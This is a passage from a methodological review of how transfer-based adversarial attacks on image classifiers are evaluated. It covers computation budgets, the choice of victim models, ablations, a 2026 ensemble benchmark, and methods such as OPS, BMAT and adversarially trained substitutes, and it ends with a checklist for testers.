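| 3DAdvDiff, all 20 versions | 200 | 15 | 60,000 |

LGV normally uses one saved network per step, but Li and colleagues used five because it transfers better that way. This is a fairer comparison than the default, but five is still a fifth as many networks as their own method uses. They ran the other baselines with the official code, so DI² used one gradient per step.

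Fine-tuning adds computation that the attacker does only once. The joint method makes three passes over each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images in each of ten epochs, or about 38 million passes. Attacking the 5,000 test images takes another 6.25 million. Plain I-FGSM needs 250,000 passes for the same images and no fine-tuning, so the joint method uses about 180 times as much computation. With 50,000 test images, the ratio would drop to about 40, because the attacker can reuse the fine-tuned network.

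A comparison with a large ratio can still be useful, but DI², the baseline, could probably do much better with more gradients. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where every untargeted attack takes ten steps, DI² averages 49.6%. DEM, which averages gradients over several copies resized by different factors, reaches 68.1%.

Unequal computation can also mislead people who are looking for unfair comparisons. Wang and colleagues note that several gradient-based attacks, such as AI-FGTM (36.3%) and AdaMSI-FGM (39.9%), do worse than the older VMI-FGSM (52.7%), and take this as a sign that the newer papers used weak baselines. That may be true, but some of VMI-FGSM's lead comes from extra computation, because it averages gradients over a neighbourhood of the image at every step, while AI-FGTM computes only one gradient per step.

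### Check the victims

The average success rate of Li and colleagues' 2023 Bayesian attack fell from 91.33% to 56.06% when they changed the victim models for their follow-up paper. The attack still averaged 94.1% on the four convolutional networks that appear in both sets, but it averaged 30.7% on the six new victims.

The mix of victims can also decide which attack comes first. On the later set, the joint method without fine-tuning beats the fine-tuned weights-only attack by 56.39% to 56.06%. The joint method does better on transformers and worse on older convolutional networks. If half of the victims were older convolutional networks instead of four in ten, with the same group averages, the weights-only attack would lead by 62.4% to 61.8%. A difference of less than a point between attacks with such different strengths therefore reflects the choice of victims more than the attacks themselves.

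Some averages include the substitute networks. In Wang and colleagues' ensemble results, a plain ensemble of four networks has an average success rate of 66.8% over thirteen networks. Four of those are the substitutes, which it fools almost every time, and its average over the other nine is 52.2%.

Two victim models with the same name may also have different weights. Wang and colleagues point out that torchvision has updated its ResNet weights, and that the new ones are more robust because they were trained with stronger data augmentation. They recommend evaluating attacks on the new weights. An attack that looks strong against the old ResNet-50 may do worse against the new one.

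They also recommend saving adversarial examples as standard image files before testing them. With steps of 1.6 levels, a pixel value that moves up seven times and down three ends 6.4 levels above where it started, which a standard image file can't store. Saving the file rounds such values slightly, so an attack that works only on the unrounded values would fail in practice.

### Look for an ablation that isolates the averaging

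Separating the effect of averaging from everything else takes four runs with the same substitute and victims:

- the plain attack;
- the attack with one random draw per step;
- the attack with M random draws per step;
- the plain attack with M times as many steps.

The Ghost Networks experiments included the first three. With a ResNet-50 substitute, using ten new ghost networks per step beat the plain attack by 19.6 points. Drawing a single new network per step, which takes no extra computation, accounted for 7.1 of those points.

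Wu and colleagues ran the fourth comparison for Gaussian noise and found that extra plain steps produced only a small part of the gain. Dai and Xiao's ablation of random down-sampling includes neither the second comparison nor the fourth.

Methods that fine-tune the substitute need one more run, an attack on the fine-tuned network without random weight sampling, to measure how much of the gain comes from fine-tuning alone. In LGV, a single network with the averaged weights gave more than half of the full method's gain.

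A method tuned for the test conditions also has an advantage over one that isn't. Li and colleagues chose the settings for their ablation on separate images, which keeps the test images out of the tuning. But in their main comparison, they ran the baselines with the settings from each baseline's official code, which other people had chosen, often for a different budget or number of steps.

### Find where more samples stop helping

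Guo's attack, OPS, provides a useful cost curve. At each of T steps, it draws N_e random perturbations, applies N_p random image transformations to each perturbed image, and averages the gradients together with the gradient at the unaltered image. The number of gradient evaluations is

$$T\,(N_p N_e + 1)$$

Guo plots attack success on a vision transformer (ViT) against running time, using a ResNet-18 substitute. The chart has printed values for five success rates, which apparently belong to the five largest settings. These settings all use ten steps.

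| N_p = N_e | Gradient evaluations | Success on ViT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010 | 71.2% |
| 15 | 2,260 | 74.6% |
| 20 | 4,010 | 75.3% |
| 25 | 6,260 | 75.0% |
| 30 | 9,010 | 76.3% |

Going from 1,010 to 2,260 evaluations raises the success rate by 3.4 points. Quadrupling the computation after that adds only 1.7. With 1,000 test images, a success rate near 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the last four results are hard to tell apart, though the comparison is somewhat more precise than this suggests because every row uses the same images. The largest setting takes about nine times the computation of the first row for a gain of around 5 points.

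A tester can draw the same curve for any randomized attack by doubling the number of samples until the gain from doubling is smaller than the standard error. For a method that samples both weights and inputs, it makes sense to double M and S separately, since extra noise patterns can't reduce the error from using too few networks.

### Check defended victims

Success rates on defended networks need to be corrected for the many mistakes these networks make without any attack. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, I-FGSM has a 39.7% success rate against an adversarially trained network, and several other weak attacks score within a point or two of that. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 in *Defense That Attacks* classifies 60.59% of unattacked images correctly, so it gets about 39% wrong. Wang and colleagues' network probably has a similar error rate, so I-FGSM probably causes almost no additional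 errors.

If e is the error rate without an attack and r is the rate with one, the share of correctly classified images that the attack fools is

$$\frac{r-e}{1-e}$$

This assumes that images the network already mislabels stay mislabelled. With e = 40%, the benchmark's results for the adversarially trained network become:

| Attack | Reported success | Share of correct images fooled |
|---|---|---|
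| I-FGSM | 39.7% | About 0% |
| Bayesian substitute | 48.6% | 14% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 35% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 51% |

The Bayesian attack appears about two thirds as strong as DRA based on the reported figures, but it is less than a third as strong after the correction.

Attacks also rank differently against different defences, and an average over several defences hides this. TI fools ordinary victims less often than DI², but it does better against DiffPure, which cleans the image with a diffusion model before classifying it (32.3% vs. 19.9%). Against HGD, which uses a trained denoiser, TI does worse (25.4% vs. 42.0%).

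A transfer attack's low success rate on a defended victim isn't evidence that the victim is robust. Li and colleagues' joint method fooled an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B 8.14% of the time. Under AutoAttack, a strong standard test that uses the victim's own gradients, the same network is 55.82% accurate, so it misclassifies about 44% of images. The two figures come from different test images and possibly different perturbation budgets, but the gap is much too large to treat the transfer result as a measure of the network's robustness.

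### The 2026 benchmark of ensemble attacks

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks, sorted them into six categories, and tested them under common settings. The test uses 1,000 ImageNet images, a perturbation budget of 16/255, and ten steps of 1.6/255, with momentum as the default. The victim models are four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences: adversarial training, randomized smoothing, HGD, and the purification methods DiffPure and NRP.

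The ensemble category contains the Bayesian substitute, called MBA, as well as SVRE and three other ways of combining networks. AdaEA adjusts each network's weight during the attack, SMER learns the weights by reinforcement learning, and CWA searches for flat regions where the networks' loss peaks lie close together. According to the caption, the substitutes are a ResNet-50, a VGG-16, a MobileNet-v2 and an Inception v3. The last three columns below are averages calculated from the results for each network.

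| Attack | All 13 networks | 4 transformers | 5 defences | 9 networks not listed as substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian substitute | 74.1% | 71.0% | 56.6% | 63.0% |
| AdaEA | 67.1% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 52.6% |
| Plain ensemble | 66.8% | 54.4% | 50.4% | 52.2% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 54.2% | 49.2% | 51.4% |
| SMER | 65.3% | 55.3% | 48.7% | 51.7% |
| CWA | 59.7% | 39.7% | 46.0% | 43.2% |
| LGV | 58.8% | 44.6% | 44.1% | 44.4% |
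| Ghost Networks | 43.9% | 24.7% | 34.5% | 30.1% |

The Bayesian attack has the highest average in every column, and its lead grows from 7.0 to 10.4 points when the substitutes are left out. These results independently support Li and colleagues' claims, at a larger budget and with fewer steps than they used. But against NRP, the Bayesian attack reached 82.3%, while the plain ensemble reached 93.8%.

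The attacks may not all have used the same substitutes. Ghost Networks fooled the ResNet-50 99.3% of the time but the Inception v3 only 51.6%, which would be strange if it had used both as substitutes. It probably used only the ResNet-50. The original versions of LGV and the Bayesian attack also start from one network, and they may have done so here. If so, the Bayesian attack used one architecture to beat ensembles of four, which would make its result more impressive. The last column would also be wrong to leave out three of its victims.

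The attacks also used different amounts of computation. All of them take ten steps, but with four networks, the plain ensemble needs four gradients per step and SVRE needs about 20. Wang and colleagues don't say how many networks the Bayesian attack drew per step, and their comparison doesn't count the computation used for its fine-tuning. They recommend that future papers report how much computation attacks use.

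They also conclude that averaging with equal weights is suboptimal and that adaptive methods such as SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER do better, but their results don't support this. AdaEA beats the plain ensemble by 0.3 points, and the other three do worse. SVRE takes about five times as many gradients as the plain ensemble. It did much better than a plain ensemble in Li and colleagues' 2023 comparison, which used a smaller budget and 50 steps.

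The best ensemble attack isn't the best attack in the benchmark. With only a ResNet-50 substitute, OPS averages 91.2% and DRA 86.4%. Someone with time to run only one attack needs to compare across categories, though Wang and colleagues warn against doing so directly because an attacker can combine methods from several of them.

### OPS and 3DTAB

OPS is the strongest untargeted attack in Wang and colleagues' tables. Its average success rate is 94.8% on the four transformers and 82.0% on the five defences, compared with 71.0% and 56.6% for the Bayesian substitute. OPS randomizes only the input and does no fine-tuning.

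OPS takes its transformations from common data augmentations, the rescaling in SI, and the random resizing and padding in DI². It also chains several of them to get stronger changes, and it draws its noise from ranges of several sizes. An attack that uses both mild and severe changes depends less on finding one best noise level, which may be part of its advantage over plain Gaussian noise.

Guo describes this as augmenting the model, because a network that first transforms its input is in effect a different network. Guo argues that the victim lies in a neighbourhood of the substitute, so an attacker should sample other networks from that neighbourhood. Guo measures the distance between two networks by the difference between their average losses, which means two networks that make the same number of mistakes on completely different images can be at distance zero. Networks that are close by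 this measure need not share gradients or weaknesses, so the case for OPS depends on its results.

The paper's chart shows each attack's running time and memory alongside its success rate, so readers can compare attacks with similar running times. But Wang and colleagues' benchmark gives only one number for OPS, 91.2%, without its gradient count. That result may have taken hundreds of gradients per step, so it isn't evidence that OPS would beat the Bayesian substitute at equal computation.

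OPS also works on 3D point clouds, where the transformations are mainly rigid motions that move or turn the whole object. Guo found no public benchmark for transfer attacks on point clouds and built 3DTAB, which includes recent classifiers and attacks in a common code base. Testers could use it to settle questions that separate papers can't, such as how strong PF-Attack is, and to do the runs missing from Dai and Xiao's ablation.

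### The bilevel-minimax attack

Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, change the substitute's weights during the attack, but not at random. Their method, BMAT, lets the substitute defend itself while the attacker searches for a perturbation:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \min_{w}\ \left[L(x+\delta, y, w) + \tau L(x, y, w)\right]$$

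Updates to the weights w push the model to classify the attacked image correctly, and the term with τ keeps it accurate on the original image. One backward pass gives the gradients for both δ and w. The weights return to their original values before each new round.

BMAT nests the search above inside a second problem, which looks for a starting perturbation from which that search ends with a high loss on another network. The other network is an Inception v3 in the main experiments, but it can also be a randomly altered copy of the substitute. An ordinary ten-step iterative attack then starts from the point BMAT found.

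Liu and colleagues compare attacks at a fixed number of backward passes, which few papers do. The substitute is a ResNet-50, and the success rates are averages over ten victim models. RAP searches for flat regions of the loss, and BETAK learns a starting point from an ensemble.

| Attack | Backward passes | Average success | Running time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 8.24% | 2.68 s | 3.21 GB |
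| PGD | 40 | 8.00% | 3.15 s | 3.22 GB |
| RAP | 40 | 5.44% | 3.07 s | 3.75 GB |
| RAP | 400 | 9.68% | 6.91 s | 5.46 GB |
| BETAK | 40 | 12.06% | 6.37 s | 22.69 GB |
| BMAT | 40 | 15.03% | 4.64 s | 7.89 GB |

PGD does no better with 40 passes than with 10, so extra passes alone don't explain BMAT's advantage. Running time is a poor measure of the number of passes here, since PGD takes only 18% longer with 40 than with 10. Most of the time must go to fixed overhead.

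The count of 40 passes for BMAT may be too low. Liu and colleagues' settings elsewhere in the paper, three rounds of ten inner steps followed by ten final steps, already add up to 40. Updating the starting point after each round takes further computation, which they name as the method's limitation. BMAT also takes about 1.5 seconds longer than PGD with the same nominal number of passes. If 30 extra PGD passes take 0.47 seconds, as the first two rows suggest, 1.5 seconds is enough time for about 95 more.

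The ten-step PGD baseline also varies within the paper, averaging 8.24% in this comparison but 13.37% in the main results. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. A separate test that starts from the higher figure gives 13.73% for PGD and 18.64% for BMAT at 40 passes, a gain of about 5 points.

The equal-budget comparison leaves out the Bayesian substitute. It appears in another test, in which every attack also uses momentum and DI²:

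| Attack | Average success | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| No Bayesian substitute, no BMAT | 39.53% | 0.347 s |
| Bayesian substitute | 43.86% | 0.348 s |
| Bayesian substitute with BMAT, fast version | 46.76% | 1.509 s |
| Bayesian substitute with BMAT, full version | 48.74% | 1.598 s |

BMAT adds 2.9 to 4.9 points to the Bayesian attack but takes more than four times as long. A fair comparison would give the Bayesian attack four times as many weight samples, but the paper doesn't include this test.

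Liu and colleagues' Bayesian attack is also much weaker than the original. In the main results, it raises PGD's average only from 13.4% to 16.4%, whereas Li and colleagues' 2023 attack went from 27.69% to 91.33%. The victim models differ, and Liu and colleagues mention sampling the weights but not the ten epochs of fine-tuning that gave the original most of its gain. A baseline named after a published method may therefore be a much weaker version of it.

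Liu and colleagues' average gain of 23.28% is relative to the baseline, whereas Li and colleagues' headline gain of 19.14% is in percentage points. With plain PGD, for example, Liu and colleagues report a rise from 13.4% to 18.4%, which is a relative gain of 38% but only 5 points. Li and colleagues' rise from 56.06% to 75.20% is a relative gain of 34%.

### Adversarially trained networks as substitutes

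Choosing a different substitute can matter as much as sampling, and it requires no extra computation during the attack if a suitable network is already available. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions of the same architectures. The transfer test used four small substitutes and eight larger victims of each kind, 2,000 ImageNet images, and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Every test used the same attack, MIG, which adds momentum and averages the gradients of 20 copies of the image, ranging from nearly black to full brightness.

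The table gives the victims' accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean better transfer. Each is an average over 32 pairs of networks.

| Substitute | Adversarially trained victims | Ordinary victims |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The switch in substitutes lowers the accuracy of adversarially trained victims by 35 points. Adversarially trained models from the same families classify roughly 59% to 69% of images correctly without an attack, so ordinary substitutes did fairly little damage. Testing these victims only with ordinary substitutes would have greatly overestimated their resistance to transfer attacks.

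The adversarially trained substitutes also did 6.3 points better against ordinary victims. This seems consistent with Li and colleagues' results, where a mild input penalty helped transfer to ordinary victims and a strong one hurt it, because the training in *Defense That Attacks* used a budget of only 2/255, which makes a network mildly robust. Together, the results suggest using a mildly robust substitute when the victim's training is unknown, although neither paper tested exactly this with the other's attack.

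The paper's explanation is that adversarial training teaches networks to use features that people would recognize. For a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. Perturbations to features that many networks share should transfer better. This explanation fits the results, but the evidence is a few example images.

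The adversarially trained and ordinarily trained substitutes are compared using the same attack, so the attack computation is equal, but adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training. Among tests of the newer attacks, Liu and colleagues' test at 40 passes comes closest to an equal budget. Neither paper compares its method with a fully fine-tuned Bayesian substitute at equal computation, so we don't know whether the Bayesian approach still works best for a given amount of computation. An adversarially trained substitute could also be a starting point for Bayesian sampling.

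### Checklist

1. Count gradient evaluations per input, including all attempts and substitutes. Divide the cost of any fine-tuning by the number of inputs and add it.
2. Give a cheap baseline with momentum and DI² the same total, and tune it on the same separate images.
3. Remove the substitutes from the average, and list success separately for convolutional victims, transformers and defences.
4. Check that the baselines are full versions of the methods they are named after, and that the victims have the same weights in every comparison.
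5. Compare one random draw per step with several, and with a plain attack that takes more steps. For a fine-tuned substitute, also attack it without sampling.
6. Double the number of samples until the gain is within the sampling error.
7. Measure each victim's error rate without an attack, and test saved image files.
8. Against a defended victim, include an adversarially trained substitute.
9. Convert relative gains into percentage points.
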